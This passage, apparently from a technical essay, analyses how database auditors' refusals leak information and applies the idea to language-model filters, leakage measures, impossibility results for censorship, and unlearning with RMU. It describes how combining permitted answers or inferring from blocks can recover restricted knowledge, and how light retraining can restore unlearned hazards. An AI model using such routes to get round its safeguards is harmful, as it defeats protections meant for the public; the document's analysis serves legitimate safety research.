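Sometimes a refusal leads to a breach only after a later question is answered. In another of Shmatikov's examples, adapted here to exam marks, each mark is between 0 and 100, and a breach means narrowing a mark to a one-point range. The auditor refuses to give the sum of Ana's and Ben's marks. It would refuse only if the sum were at most 1 or at least 199, so both marks are near 0 or both are near 100. The auditor then reports that Ben's and Cleo's marks add up to 50. Ben's mark therefore can't be near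 100, so he and Ana each have between 0 and 1, and Cleo has between 49 and 50. An auditor that had recorded only its answers, and not its refusals, would have found the second question harmless, because a sum of 50 by itself leaves each mark anywhere from 0 to 50.

In all three cases, the auditor's decision depended on data the questioner couldn't see, so the decision revealed information about those data. Kenthapadi reports in a Stanford doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, that earlier work had overlooked this, and that an attacker could use some of the auditors that work had proposed to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database.

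The auditor could refuse some harmless questions at random. A refusal would then no longer prove anything, but it would still be evidence. Suppose the questioner knows the total is 15 and thinks there is a 50% chance that the company paid everyone the same bonus. When asked for the maximum, the auditor always refuses if the bonuses are equal. If they aren't, the question is harmless, and the auditor refuses it 10% of the time. After a refusal, the questioner should put the chance of equal bonuses at about 91%.

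As with random noise, the auditor would also have to respond the same way whenever a question was repeated. It would then need to recognise the same question in different words, which may be impossible in general. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) warn of a similar problem with differencing. If the query language is rich enough, there may be no procedure for deciding whether two questions together single out one person.

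### Refusals that anyone could have predicted

*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013; first presented in 2005) removes the leak by restricting what the auditor may use. Let q₁, …, qₜ be the questions so far, including the new one, and a₁, …, aₜ₋₁ the answers to the earlier ones. An auditor is simulatable if it decides whether to answer qₜ using only these questions and answers, and not the true answer to qₜ or anything else in the database. The questioner has seen all of this information, and so could run the same program and predict every refusal.

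When an ordinary auditor refuses a query, the questioner can rule out every database for which the auditor would have answered. A simulatable auditor makes the same decision for every database that fits the answers so far, so its refusal rules out none of them.

The auditor checks every possible answer to a new question that is consistent with the record, and refuses if any of them would expose someone. Once the questioner knows that three people's bonuses total 15, a maximum of 5 would expose all three people, because each bonus would have to be 5. The auditor therefore refuses to give the maximum whether the bonuses are 5, 5 and 5 or 2, 4 and 9, so the questioner learns nothing from the refusal.

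The table applies this rule to Deng's example, after the auditor has reported that the largest bonus among A, B, C and D is 10. It treats the bonuses as numbers with no fixed minimum or maximum.

| The questioner asks for the largest bonus among | Possible answers that would expose someone | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Anything below 10, because D must then have 10 | Refuse |
| A, B | None | Answer |
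| A, B, C, D, E | Anything above 10, because E must then have that amount | Refuse |
| A, B, C, D, E, F | None | Answer |

The auditor can answer about A and B because, whatever the answer, at least two people could hold the maximum in each group. Infinitely many answers are possible, but the auditor needs to check only a few cases, because all that matters is whether the new answer is below, equal to or above the earlier ones.

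### Exact values and shifted beliefs

Kenthapadi and colleagues use two definitions of a breach. Under the classical one, a breach happens when the questioner can determine someone's value exactly. They proved that simulatable auditing of maximums is possible under this definition. For totals of unbounded numbers, the linear algebra check is already simulatable because it never uses the answers.

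The classical definition permits some very revealing answers. If two salaries can each be anything from $0 to $100,000 and their total is $198,000, both people must earn at least $98,000. The linear algebra check allows this answer because the total doesn't determine either salary exactly.

The second definition compares what the questioner believes before and after the answers. The probability that someone's value lies in any given small range must not change too much. If every salary up to $100,000 was equally likely at first, and the answers reveal that a given person earns at least $98,000, the probability of that range has risen from 2% to 100%, which is clearly a breach. Learning the total salary of 1,000 people would normally change the probabilities for any one of them only slightly.

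Kenthapadi and colleagues proved that simulatable auditing of totals is possible under this definition. Their auditor can't use the true answer, so it generates random databases that fit the earlier answers and calculates what the new answer would be in each. It refuses if too many of those answers would shift the probabilities too far. This method leaves a small risk of a harmful answer. Unlike differential privacy, it also requires an assumption about how likely each value was before anyone asked a question.

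When the secrets are bits, as in Dinur and Nissim's model, a simulatable auditor must tolerate a small risk of disclosure to answer any counts. Shmatikov points out that a count over any group could equal the size of the group, which would show that everyone in it has a 1. An auditor that had to rule out every exact disclosure would therefore refuse the first count. Yet if the bits were as random as coin flips, a count over 50 people would be 0 or 50 only about once in 560 trillion times.

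### Harmless questions that go unanswered

Simulatable auditing refuses more often than it needs to. Suppose a questioner knows that three bonuses total 15 and asks for the largest. If the bonuses are 2, 4 and 9, answering 9 would expose nobody. But the auditor decides without looking at the bonuses, so it has to refuse because the largest could have been 5, which would reveal that all three were 5. Making refusals completely uninformative is enough to stop them leaking, but a system could instead let them reveal some information and keep track of it.

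*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* takes that approach. Its auditor works out everything that each refusal reveals and uses it, along with the past answers, to check later questions. In the exam example, it would record that Ana and Ben are both at the bottom of the scale or both at the top, and could then detect the danger in reporting a sum of 50 for Ben and Cleo. This takes more computation, because each audit becomes a series of optimization problems. In the bonus example, the refusal alone exposes all three people, so the auditor has to work out what a refusal would reveal before it refuses.

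Nabar, Marthi and colleagues found in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (2006) that auditing totals leads to few refusals when the database is large. Linear algebra explains why size helps. With 100 employees, the auditor can give at most 99 totals that can't be worked out from one another, because a hundredth would determine every salary. With a million employees, the limit is 999,999. Once the auditor reaches the limit, it can answer only questions whose answers already follow from its earlier ones.

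Those 99 totals would leave very little protection, though, because any one salary would determine the rest. Any employee who knew their own salary could calculate the other 99, even though the auditor would have met the classical definition throughout.

### The difficulty of checking bits

The linear algebra check can miss a breach when only certain values are possible. Shmatikov gives an example with four unknowns:

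x + y + w = 1
y + z = 1
x + z = 1

If the unknowns can be any numbers, there are infinitely many solutions, such as x = y = 0.3, z = 0.7 and w = 0.4. If each must be 0 or 1, there is only one, so three harmless-looking counts are enough to determine all four bits. The last two equations make x and y equal. They can't both be 1, because w would then have to be −1, so x and y are 0, and z and w are 1.

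An auditor for bits therefore has to search for solutions of zeros and ones, which is much harder. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved that deciding whether a set of counts determines anyone's bit is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every set of counts unless P equals NP, which is still an open question. Some sets are easy, but an auditor that must answer promptly can't rely on getting only those.

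They also found a quick, conservative test. Suppose everyone with a 1 has a partner with a 0, and the two partners always appear in the same questions. Swapping their bits would leave every count unchanged, so the counts can't reveal who has which. The auditor answers only if it can pair everyone up like this, so it refuses some safe questions. Because the test uses the actual bits, an online auditor relying on it could leak information through its refusals.

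### Keeping a complete record

All of these methods need a complete record of what the questioner has learned. If the auditor had released the totals for A and B and for B and C but lost its record of the first, it would treat the total for A and C as safe to release, and the questioner could then calculate all three salaries.

The record of past questions can be compact when those questions ask for totals. Deng explains that Audit Expert stores a simplified set of rows instead of the original questions. It never needs more rows than there are people, and the time to add a question grows with the square of the number of people. Other kinds of auditing are more demanding. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* says that existing methods take a lot of time and memory, especially when they must stop a questioner from narrowing a value down to a small range.

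The record should also include what the questioner already knew. B knows B's own salary, so B can work out what A and C earn from the total for A and B and the total for B and C. To prevent this, the auditor has to treat B's salary as an answer it has already given to B.

Users may also share their answers. One user could ask for the total of A and B and the total of B and C, while another asks for the total of A and C. An auditor that keeps a separate record for each user would answer all three questions. The cautious solution is to keep one record for all users, as if they were a single questioner. The auditor would then refuse the second user's first question, and a malicious user could use up most of the safe answers.

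A shared record also creates a new leak, because the second user could infer from the refusal that somebody else had asked about A, B or C. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) found in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that filters that combine information across users can similarly reveal what other users have asked.

### Do blocks on language models leak in the same way?

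Debenedetti and colleagues distinguish filters on the requests sent to a model from filters on its output. They found that filters meant to stop a model from repeating its training data can leak information about that data. But they were studying privacy, and the theorems on simulatable auditing don't cover language models, so what follows is an analogy with query auditing, not a proven result.

Suppose a company's AI assistant can read the payroll file, and a filter blocks every request about Dana's salary. The filter decides from the request alone, so the user gets the same block whatever Dana earns. Like a refusal from a simulatable auditor, the block shows which topics the filter covers but nothing about the answer. Now suppose the filter instead reads the assistant's draft answer and blocks it only if it contains Dana's actual salary. Whether the user is blocked now depends on her salary,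 just as the earlier auditor's refusal depended on the largest bonus, which it looked up before refusing.

Fable's classifiers combine the two designs by checking both what the model reads and what it writes. A block can't depend on a draft if Fable hasn't written anything yet, but it may if it comes partway through a reply. A model's own refusal is harder to classify. The same weights produce the refusal and hold the knowledge, and a user can't tell whether the model declined because of the request's wording or what it would otherwise have said.

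A filter that decides from the request alone has to consider every answer the model might give, so it blocks some requests that would have had harmless answers. A filter that reads the draft answer can let those requests through, but its blocks may then reveal something about the drafts. Anthropic accepted many unnecessary blocks when it launched Fable, but its stated reason was the danger of misuse, not of leaking information through blocks.

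A single block on a chatbot usually reveals far less than the refusal in the bonus example, which had only one possible explanation. A filter may block a request because it is hazardous, because it falls within the safety margin, or by mistake. The last two kinds of block are unnecessary, and much like random refusals, they make any given block weaker evidence, but still some evidence.

Unlike a simulatable auditor, a request filter also doesn't check each new answer against the whole record of earlier questions and answers. The answers it permits may therefore reveal removed knowledge, even if its refusals reveal nothing.

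Even a complete record of answers might not be enough. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret in its context (the text it has been given to work with), its harmless answers carry some information about the secret. For example, the model's output on routine tasks allowed inferences about users' stored memories. Because the secrets were in the context, this result applies more directly to an assistant with a payroll file than to hazardous knowledge in a model's weights. But it points to a problem that database auditors don't have. They know exactly whose salaries went into each total, whereas nobody can list all the facts that influenced a paragraph from a language model.

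## From database rows to hazardous knowledge

The reconstruction theorems describe a table with one row per person. To apply them to a chatbot, someone would have to specify what the secret is, what counts as an answer, and how much each answer reveals. Several lessons from databases still apply to chatbots, but most of the guarantees don't.

### What carries over

People first tried to protect privacy by removing the names from a dataset and treating the rest as safe. Dwork and Roth describe two failures of this approach. Someone identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching "anonymized" records with the voter register. Others identified Netflix subscribers by comparing the company's anonymized viewing records with the public film site IMDb. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, points out that the privacy rules had been applied correctly but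 took no account of information from elsewhere.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that developers make the same mistake with language model safeguards, checking whether each response is acceptable but overlooking what someone could infer from several acceptable ones. The paper distinguishes two kinds of malicious user. One tries to make the model produce a particular forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. The other learns what they can from permitted outputs, so they can succeed partially. A refusal score like BioTIER's covers only the forbidden outputs.

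Experiments also show the danger from permitted outputs. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that a weak model answered far more restricted questions when given a guarded model's harmless answers than it did alone.

Outside knowledge matters for chatbots as it did for the payroll totals, which revealed a salary only to someone who knew the new colleague's start date. As *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) explains, Dwork and Naor proved that no limit on what people can infer from a database holds whatever they already know, although limits may hold for particular states of outside knowledge.

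Leakage also builds up from one answer to the next. With differential privacy, the owner of a database can add up the leaks and be sure of the total. For other kinds of secret, addition works only under extra conditions that a language model may not meet.

### Why no reconstruction theorem applies directly

Differential privacy deliberately lets general facts through, as it did with the surgeons' salaries. In the textbook example, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. Dwork imagines a smoker called Mary whose insurance premiums rise because of the finding, whether or not the study included her record. She may also benefit if the finding persuades her to quit.

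Hazardous knowledge is more like the finding than like Mary's record. It consists of facts about how the world works, and many documents may support the same fact. A developer could train a model so that its behaviour barely depended on any one document, but the model would still learn facts that a thousand documents supported.

Protecting whole groups of documents doesn't solve this. Bai, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* that the guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of the group. If ε is 0.01 for one document, it is 10 for a group of 1,000, and a guarantee that weak isn't of much use. In their example of infectious disease records, removing one patient's record hides little if relatives' records show the same outbreak. Only an empty database would be a safe comparison, and a system that answered almost as if its database were empty would be useless.

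The questions also differ. Dinur and Nissim's questioner receives counts over known groups, and every count restricts the same n unknown bits, whereas an explanation of how vaccines work doesn't restrict a fixed list of unknowns. Nobody can say how many separate facts make up a piece of hazardous knowledge, so there is no n from which to calculate a safe level of error or a dangerous number of questions.

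A database owner chooses the noise and knows how large it is, whereas a language model's errors have no known maximum and can be correlated. A model that has learned a misconception may repeat it in answers to many different questions, so asking more questions won't average the error away. The linear program tolerates up to 23.9% of answers being wrong if the rest are accurate, but on an obscure topic, most of a model's answers could be wrong.

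Knowing a fact is also different from being able to act on it. In the payroll example, the breach is complete once someone knows the salary. But a person could read everything ever written about making violins and still be unable to make one, for lack of tools and practice. Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP don't measure that gap, so a model's high score is only weak evidence that someone could use it to do harm. A person who already has the skills and most of the facts, though, may need only one more fact. Recovering 95% of a database is a serious breach in Dinur and Nissim's terms, but 95% of a procedure might be useless or more than enough, depending on a person's skills and what they already know.

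For these reasons, no reconstruction theorem establishes how many harmless answers would be enough to rebuild a piece of hazardous knowledge, or proves that a particular filter must fail.

### Protecting a chosen secret

Pufferfish privacy, a later generalization of differential privacy, comes closer to what a chatbot developer needs. It lets the owner of the data choose which statements to protect. In an example from *Pufferfish Privacy* (Nuradha and Goldfeld, 2022), a company wants to publish each department's average salary for 2023 without revealing whether more than a certain number of employees got a raise. The averages for 2022 are already public. The secret is a fact about a department, and no single employee's record contains it.

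The owner lists the pairs of possibilities that outsiders must not be able to tell apart, such as "more than two people got a raise" and "two or fewer did". The owner also lists the beliefs an outsider might start with. An answer meets the standard if it changes the odds between the two possibilities in each pair by a factor of at most e^ε, whichever listed belief the outsider starts with. With ε at 0.1, someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely could end up at most about 52.5% sure of either.

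This freedom to choose the secret has a cost, because the leaks no longer reliably add up. Bai and colleagues construct systems in which one answer reveals nothing about any secret and two answers can reveal everything. One of their examples works with three people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each got a bonus or not on the toss of a fair coin. The system can give either of two answers:

- whether Ben's result matches Ana's, and whether Cleo's matches Ana's
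- whether the number of bonuses is odd or even

Either answer alone leaves each person's chance of a bonus at exactly 50%. But if one answer is that Ben's result differs from Ana's and Cleo's matches Ana's, and the other is that the number of bonuses is even, then Ana and Cleo got bonuses and Ben didn't. If the number were odd, only Ben would have got one. Bai and colleagues' system chooses between the two answers at random each time, so it takes three requests on average to reveal everything.

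Bai and colleagues call their examples pathological, and a real system might never behave like this. But the examples show that a belief-based definition has no built-in protection against someone combining answers. The paper also proves that for leaks to add up reliably, even after someone processes the answers further, the system must meet conditions like those of differential privacy, which the belief-based definition does not require. For a database in which the secret is true, there must be another in which it is false that would be nearly as likely to produce the same answers.

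A filter could therefore correctly score every answer at zero even though the answers together reveal the whole secret. In the bonus example, scoring single answers better would not help, because each score is already exact.

### Measuring a leak by the change in belief

Glukhov and colleagues brought this belief-based approach to language models. They start with a question that the model mustn't help anyone answer. They then compare how strongly the questioner believes the correct answer before and after using the model, and define *impermissible information leakage* as

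leakage = p(after) × log[p(after) / p(before)]

Leakage is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose an assistant must not reveal which of four pay bands Dana is in. A questioner who knows nothing gives each band a probability of 0.25. If the assistant's answers raise the questioner's probability for the correct band to 0.90, the leakage is 0.90 × log(0.90/0.25), or about 1.15 nats.

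| Belief in the correct answer before | Belief after | Leakage in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.09 |

A rise in belief from 0.10 to 0.90 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so the logarithm is the same for each. But someone with a belief of 0.009 still has almost no idea of the answer. Multiplying the logarithm by the final belief makes the second leak about a hundred times smaller than the first.

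The measure also depends on what the questioner already knew. The same answers that leak 1.15 nats to a stranger may leak only 0.11 to a colleague who was already 80% sure. That is appropriate if the aim is to measure what the model added, but it means an answer has no single leakage score, so a developer has to specify whose belief the answer would change.

Standard information theory would count any gain in certainty, including certainty about the wrong pay band. Glukhov and colleagues count only movement towards or away from the impermissible answer, because a questioner who is confidently wrong hasn't obtained what the safeguard protects. A safeguard that made people confident of false answers could therefore do well on this measure and still harm honest users.

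The number of possible answers limits how much a model can leak. With four equally likely pay bands, the leakage can't exceed log 4, or about 1.39 nats. If the questioner's belief in an answer rises from 1% to 90%, the leakage is about 4.05 nats. A multiple-choice test may therefore understate what a model could leak in reply to an open question, where the questioner has no list of options to start from.

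### A limit on many answers together

A safeguard provides what Glukhov and colleagues call *information censorship* if it keeps the expected leakage from k answers below a chosen limit ε. It must do so for every questioner in a specified set and for every choice of k questions:

the largest expected leakage, over all questioners and all sets of k questions, ≤ ε

"Expected" means averaged over the randomness in the model's answers and in the safeguard. A limit of 0.1 nats corresponds to raising a belief from 25% to just under 34%.

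A developer can't check this directly, because there are too many sets of questions. Even with only 1,000 possible questions, there are more than 166 million ways to choose three of them. Glukhov and colleagues therefore limit the leakage from each answer and prove how the total can grow. If no single answer leaks more than ε, then k answers together leak at most

kε + Σ I(answer j ; answers 1 to j − 1 | the secret), summed over j from 2 to k

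The first part is a sum, and the second corrects for dependence between the answers. I(…) measures how much better someone who already knew the secret could predict answer j after seeing the earlier answers.

The proof takes the answers in order. Two answers together leak what the first one leaks plus what the second adds for someone who has seen the first. The second answer can add more than it would leak alone, but the excess is at most the dependence term. Repeating the argument for each further answer gives the formula.

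In the bonus example, let the secret be whether Ana got a bonus. Each answer alone leaks nothing, so the simple sum is zero. But anyone who knew Ana's result could use the first answer to work out Ben's and Cleo's, and so predict whether the number of bonuses was odd or even. In ordinary information theory, the dependence term is log 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is all the uncertainty in a coin toss. The limit therefore equals the actual leak here, and all of it comes from the dependence term.

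Glukhov and colleagues note that the correction disappears if the answers are independent once the secret is fixed, or if the secret alone determines every answer. This could be realistic when a secret has one true value and each answer is a separate, noisy hint about it. It is less realistic for decomposed questioning, in which someone seeks a restricted answer by asking several questions that are each acceptable alone. The restricted answer then depends on how several facts combine, as Ana's bonus did, and the correction may account for most of the leak.

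Nuradha and Goldfeld, whose work inspired the theorem, give a general ceiling for the correction. Each answer after the first adds at most the logarithm of the number of possible answers. For a yes-or-no answer, the ceiling is 0.69 nats, but for a 100-word reply with 10,000 choices for each word, it is about 921 nats. The higher ceiling gives no protection, because Dana's pay band holds only 1.39 nats altogether.

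The theorem also doesn't cover adaptive questioners, since it assumes that the questions are chosen in advance and that the safeguard has no memory of earlier conversations. Nuradha and Goldfeld have a version for adaptive questions that needs no correction for dependence, but its condition is stricter because it limits what each new answer would leak to someone who had seen all the earlier ones. To meet that condition, a filter would normally need a record of those answers, as a query auditor does. Differential privacy doesn't need this record, because its limit on each answer holds whatever the questioner already knows.

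### The cost in usefulness

Glukhov and colleagues describe one safeguard that would meet their standard. It returns the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. They set

t = ε / (the largest expected leakage from any single answer)

or t = 1 if that leakage is already within the limit. The idea comes from randomized response, a technique that protects people who answer sensitive survey questions.

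If the worst single answer leaks 1.15 nats and the limit is 0.1, then t is about 0.087, so the system can return only about 9% of its answers. An empty reply has no value to an honest user, so the system's expected usefulness also falls to about 9%. This reduction applies to every question the safeguard covers, including those whose answers would leak nothing.

A limit that covers many questions forces the system to withhold far more answers. To keep the total at 0.1 nats over 100 questions, assuming the answers are independent, the system would have to limit each answer to 0.001 nats. It could then return fewer than one answer in a thousand. The developer would also need to know that nobody could ask more than 100 questions, which is hard to ensure when one person can open several accounts.

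Even this doesn't rule out a serious leak. An answer that gets through is complete, so about 9 in every 100 people who asked the worst question once would become 90% sure of Dana's pay band, even though the average leakage would be within the limit. Controlling the average may be reasonable for pay bands, but with hazardous knowledge, one person with a complete answer could be enough for a catastrophe, however low the average across all users. The strict form of differential privacy is stronger in this respect because it limits the leakage from every possible answer.

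No developer would deploy random withholding on these terms, and Glukhov and colleagues offer it mainly to show that the standard is achievable. They also prove that under any safeguard with a limit of ε on each answer, an honest user can learn at most ε plus two additional amounts from an answer. The first accounts for whatever the user wants to know that the restricted answer wouldn't settle, and the second for what the reply reveals about permissible conclusions.

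Suppose the safeguard protects Dana's pay band. Knowing the band wouldn't tell anyone when payday is, so the theorem allows a fully informative answer about payday. If an honest user is budgeting for a team and Dana's band is the only missing figure, the theorem allows only a much less informative answer. Usefulness therefore has to fall where honest and malicious users need the same information, but it doesn't have to fall by the same proportion everywhere. The 9% figure comes from withholding answers without regard to the question.

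A real classifier is meant to do better by blocking only certain subjects. Where it separates those subjects from the rest correctly, most users lose nothing. In biology, Anthropic's safety margin blocks some requests that are very likely benign, which suggests that harmful and benign requests overlap substantially. Fable's fallback to a weaker model also reduces the loss. Glukhov and colleagues' theorem on random withholding assumes that a withheld answer has no value and leaks nothing, so it doesn't cover fallback answers, which have some value and may leak something.

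### The worst case has to be known

To set t, the developer needs to know the largest expected leakage from any answer to any question, for every questioner the guarantee covers. The developer can calculate this for four pay bands and a questioner with no prior knowledge, but nobody can calculate it for a chatbot and all of biology.

Underestimating the worst-case leakage breaks the guarantee without any visible sign. Suppose a developer assumes a worst case of 1.15 nats and returns 8.7% of answers, but some question would actually leak 4.05 nats. The expected leakage from that question is then about 0.35 nats, three and a half times the limit. To meet the limit, the system should have returned only 2.5% of its answers. Overestimating the leakage keeps the guarantee but makes the system less useful than necessary.

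Dwork and Naor's result implies that the developer can make a promise only about a specified set of questioners. The dangerous cases may also be the least obvious. A beginner can learn a lot from a general explanation and still be far from able to use it, but a specialist who lacks one detail might need only a single dull sentence. That sentence would look harmless to anyone who didn't know what the specialist was missing.

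The proof for random withholding also requires that an empty reply reveal nothing, which is true if the system withholds every answer with the same probability. But if a developer tried to preserve usefulness by withholding dangerous answers more often, each empty reply would be evidence that the withheld answer was dangerous, and refusals would again be informative.

The theory is therefore more useful for finding gaps in a safety claim than for setting up a filter. Anyone who claims that a system leaks at most a certain amount has to specify the questioners, the number of questions and how the answers depend on each other, and a score from separate prompts provides none of this information.

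### Can a filter judge meaning?

A filter can limit leakage only if it can tell what an answer would teach someone. An earlier paper, *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), argues that no filter can do this reliably. It separates rules about wording, such as a list of banned words, from rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for illegal acts. A program can check wording with certainty, but meaning depends partly on the reader. The sentence "Dana's pay is the same as last year" reveals Dana's salary only to someone who knows last year's figure.

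The filter has access to the text but not to what the reader already knows. The 2023 paper proves that if a filter must block every text from which some reader could recover forbidden information, and there is no limit on what readers might know, it can only permit everything or block everything. The proof also assumes a model that carries out complicated instructions without error. The models of 2023 often failed to do this, but the assumption has become more realistic as models have improved.

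A second argument in the paper is about computer code. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result, implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it has a given behaviour, which is what a perfect filter for harmful programs would have to do. The theorem is about ideal computers with unlimited memory, so, as the paper acknowledges, it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. An impossibility proof also rules out only a perfect filter, and we can learn little from it about how often a good one would fail. Virus scanners have the same limitation, and people still run them because catching most viruses is useful.

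The paper also argues that filters can't stop a questioner from combining permitted answers into forbidden text, because any such text can be divided into harmless pieces. This is true, but it doesn't by itself show that supplying the pieces reveals the text. For example, a system that supplies the letters of the alphabet leaks nothing about a secret document, since only someone who already knew the document could put them in the right order. Glukhov and his co-authors accept that a questioner must know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together, and they say that the practical risk needs case-by-case assessment. Their later leakage measure correctly finds no leak in the alphabet example, because receiving the letters doesn't change anyone's belief about what the document contains.

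One safe design in the 2023 paper permits only a fixed list of approved inputs and outputs. The developer could then, in principle, check every combination in advance. But the model would become a large lookup table, and there would be so many combinations that checking them would take a great deal of work. The paper recommends treating the problem as one of computer security, by controlling who has access and monitoring how they use it. Its results don't cover filters that examine a model's internal workings.

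Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. Assuming that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe, they prove that for some language models, no filter much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The difference in speed is realistic because developers want filters that use less computation than the model. A separate theorem on output filters applies even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but only where harm is itself hard to recognize.

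Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but argue that weaknesses which once seemed artificial have later caused real losses. They cite a 2016 attack that took more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but the theorems don't show that Fable or any other deployed model has this weakness. The theorems also concern filters with no access to the model's weights, while a company that filters its own model has that access and could use it.

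### Secrets that harmless text gives away

The theorems above leave open how much ordinary answers from real models reveal. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tested this with neutral material. The experimenters gave a model a word to keep secret and asked it for a short story. The word appeared in none of the stories. A second model then tried to tell which of two stories came from a model that had been given a particular word. In some tests it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models with 3 or 8 billion parameters showed no leakage, while larger ones did. Short jokes revealed almost nothing, perhaps because they involve fewer choices that the secret could influence.

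*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* formalizes this kind of inference. A challenger gives a model some context that may contain a secret. The questioner sends k permitted prompts, reads the replies, and then answers a yes-or-no question about the context, such as whether it mentions a particular event. The leakage is the questioner's advantage over chance. Each prompt can depend on earlier replies, so the framework covers the adaptive questioner that the composition theorem leaves out, but it doesn't provide the theorem's guarantee. An experiment can show that a model leaks at least a certain amount, but failure to find a leak doesn't prove that a more skilled questioner would also fail.

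In the experiments, two of the eight models leaked nothing measurable about secret numbers of four or more digits, while most of the others leaked a lot. For some models, a more forceful instruction to protect a value made it easier to infer, because avoiding the value affected the rest of the text. Similarly, a database can leak information when its decision to refuse a query depends on the data.

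These secrets were in the context, not in the weights. They were also words, numbers and yes-or-no facts, and the questioner knew what form they took. The framework's method for building up larger secrets from yes-or-no questions requires a fixed list of possible values, which hazardous knowledge doesn't have.

The paper proposes a remedy familiar from databases, which is to make a model's outputs nearly the same whatever the protected value is. For a four-digit number, a developer could test this by changing the number and comparing the outputs. For a fact the model learned in training, the natural comparison is with a model that never learned it. An external filter cannot make that comparison by reading one answer at a time.

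## Removing knowledge from a model's weights

If removal worked perfectly, a model would behave as if it had never been trained on the hazardous texts. A developer could achieve this by deleting those texts and retraining the model from scratch, but doing so for each newly recognised hazard would be far too expensive for a large model. Unlearning is meant to approximate the same result by adjusting the model after training. The developer supplies a forget set, which is text containing the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set, which is text on which the model should perform as before.

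### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing such knowledge, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Researchers still compare new methods with RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, reports lower WMDP scores than RMU's and slightly better general knowledge.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and the next layer takes that list as input. RMU trains the model so that one layer's activations become useless to the later layers when the text is hazardous but stay the same when it isn't.

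The developer first keeps an unchanged copy of the model for comparison. The program then picks a random direction u, which is a list of numbers with a total length of 1, and keeps it fixed throughout. Multiplying u by a constant c gives a target, c·u. Training then reduces the sum of two losses:

forget loss = average over forget-set tokens of ‖new activations − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain-set tokens of ‖new activations − original activations‖²

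total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The symbol ‖…‖² means the sum of the squared differences. Suppose each token had only two activations and the target was (6, 8). A forget-set token at (1, −2) would differ from the target by 5 and 10, so its forget loss would be 25 + 100 = 125, and training would pull it towards (6, 8). If a retain-set token had drifted from (2, 1) to (2, 2), its retain loss would be 1, and training would pull it back towards (2, 1). The developer sets how strongly to protect the retain set by choosing α.

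The later layers get a signal that carries little information about the text, because the target is random and the same for every forget-set token. The signal is also unusually large, which the experiments suggested makes it hard for those layers to process. RMU needs little compute because it changes the weights of only three layers.

### What RMU removed in 2024

*The WMDP Benchmark* tested RMU on three open models. Guessing would score 25% in each of the two WMDP columns. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge.

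| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

RMU did much better than earlier methods. The most effective of three older methods lowered Zephyr's biosecurity score only to 43.8%, and it also cut the model's score on a conversation test from 7.33 to 1.43. RMU lowered the conversation score only to 7.10.

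The overall MMLU score fell only slightly, but scores for virology and computer security, which are close to the hazardous subjects, fell sharply, even though those questions cover introductory material. Scores for college biology and college computer science held up. The sharp drops occurred partly because the retain set consisted of general Wikipedia articles, so nothing in the training distinguished ordinary virology from hazardous virology. The experimenters had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, because similar texts could teach the unwanted knowledge again. They didn't try to remove chemical knowledge because they weren't sure that the benefit would justify the damage.

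The removal extended beyond the published questions. The experimenters had withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to release, and Zephyr's accuracy on them was similar to its accuracy on WMDP, both before and after RMU. However, the biosecurity forget set consisted of papers that the question writers had used, so the test covered material close to what RMU had targeted and gives less assurance about hazards described in other papers.

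### Is the knowledge gone or only hard to reach?

*The WMDP Benchmark* looked for traces of the knowledge inside the altered models by training simple classifiers to read the correct answers from the activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing, which suggests that RMU does more than stop the model from choosing the right letter. But the paper also warns that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, because it changes so few layers. Several studies have since found that light further training brought back much of the supposedly removed knowledge, as Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*.

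In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish three degrees of removal. A model may only stop expressing the knowledge under ordinary prompts, it may retain weaker internal traces of the knowledge, or it may become equivalent to a model trained without the forget set. They call the last degree "true forgetting" and consider it the minimum for hazardous knowledge. None of the methods they reviewed reliably achieves it.

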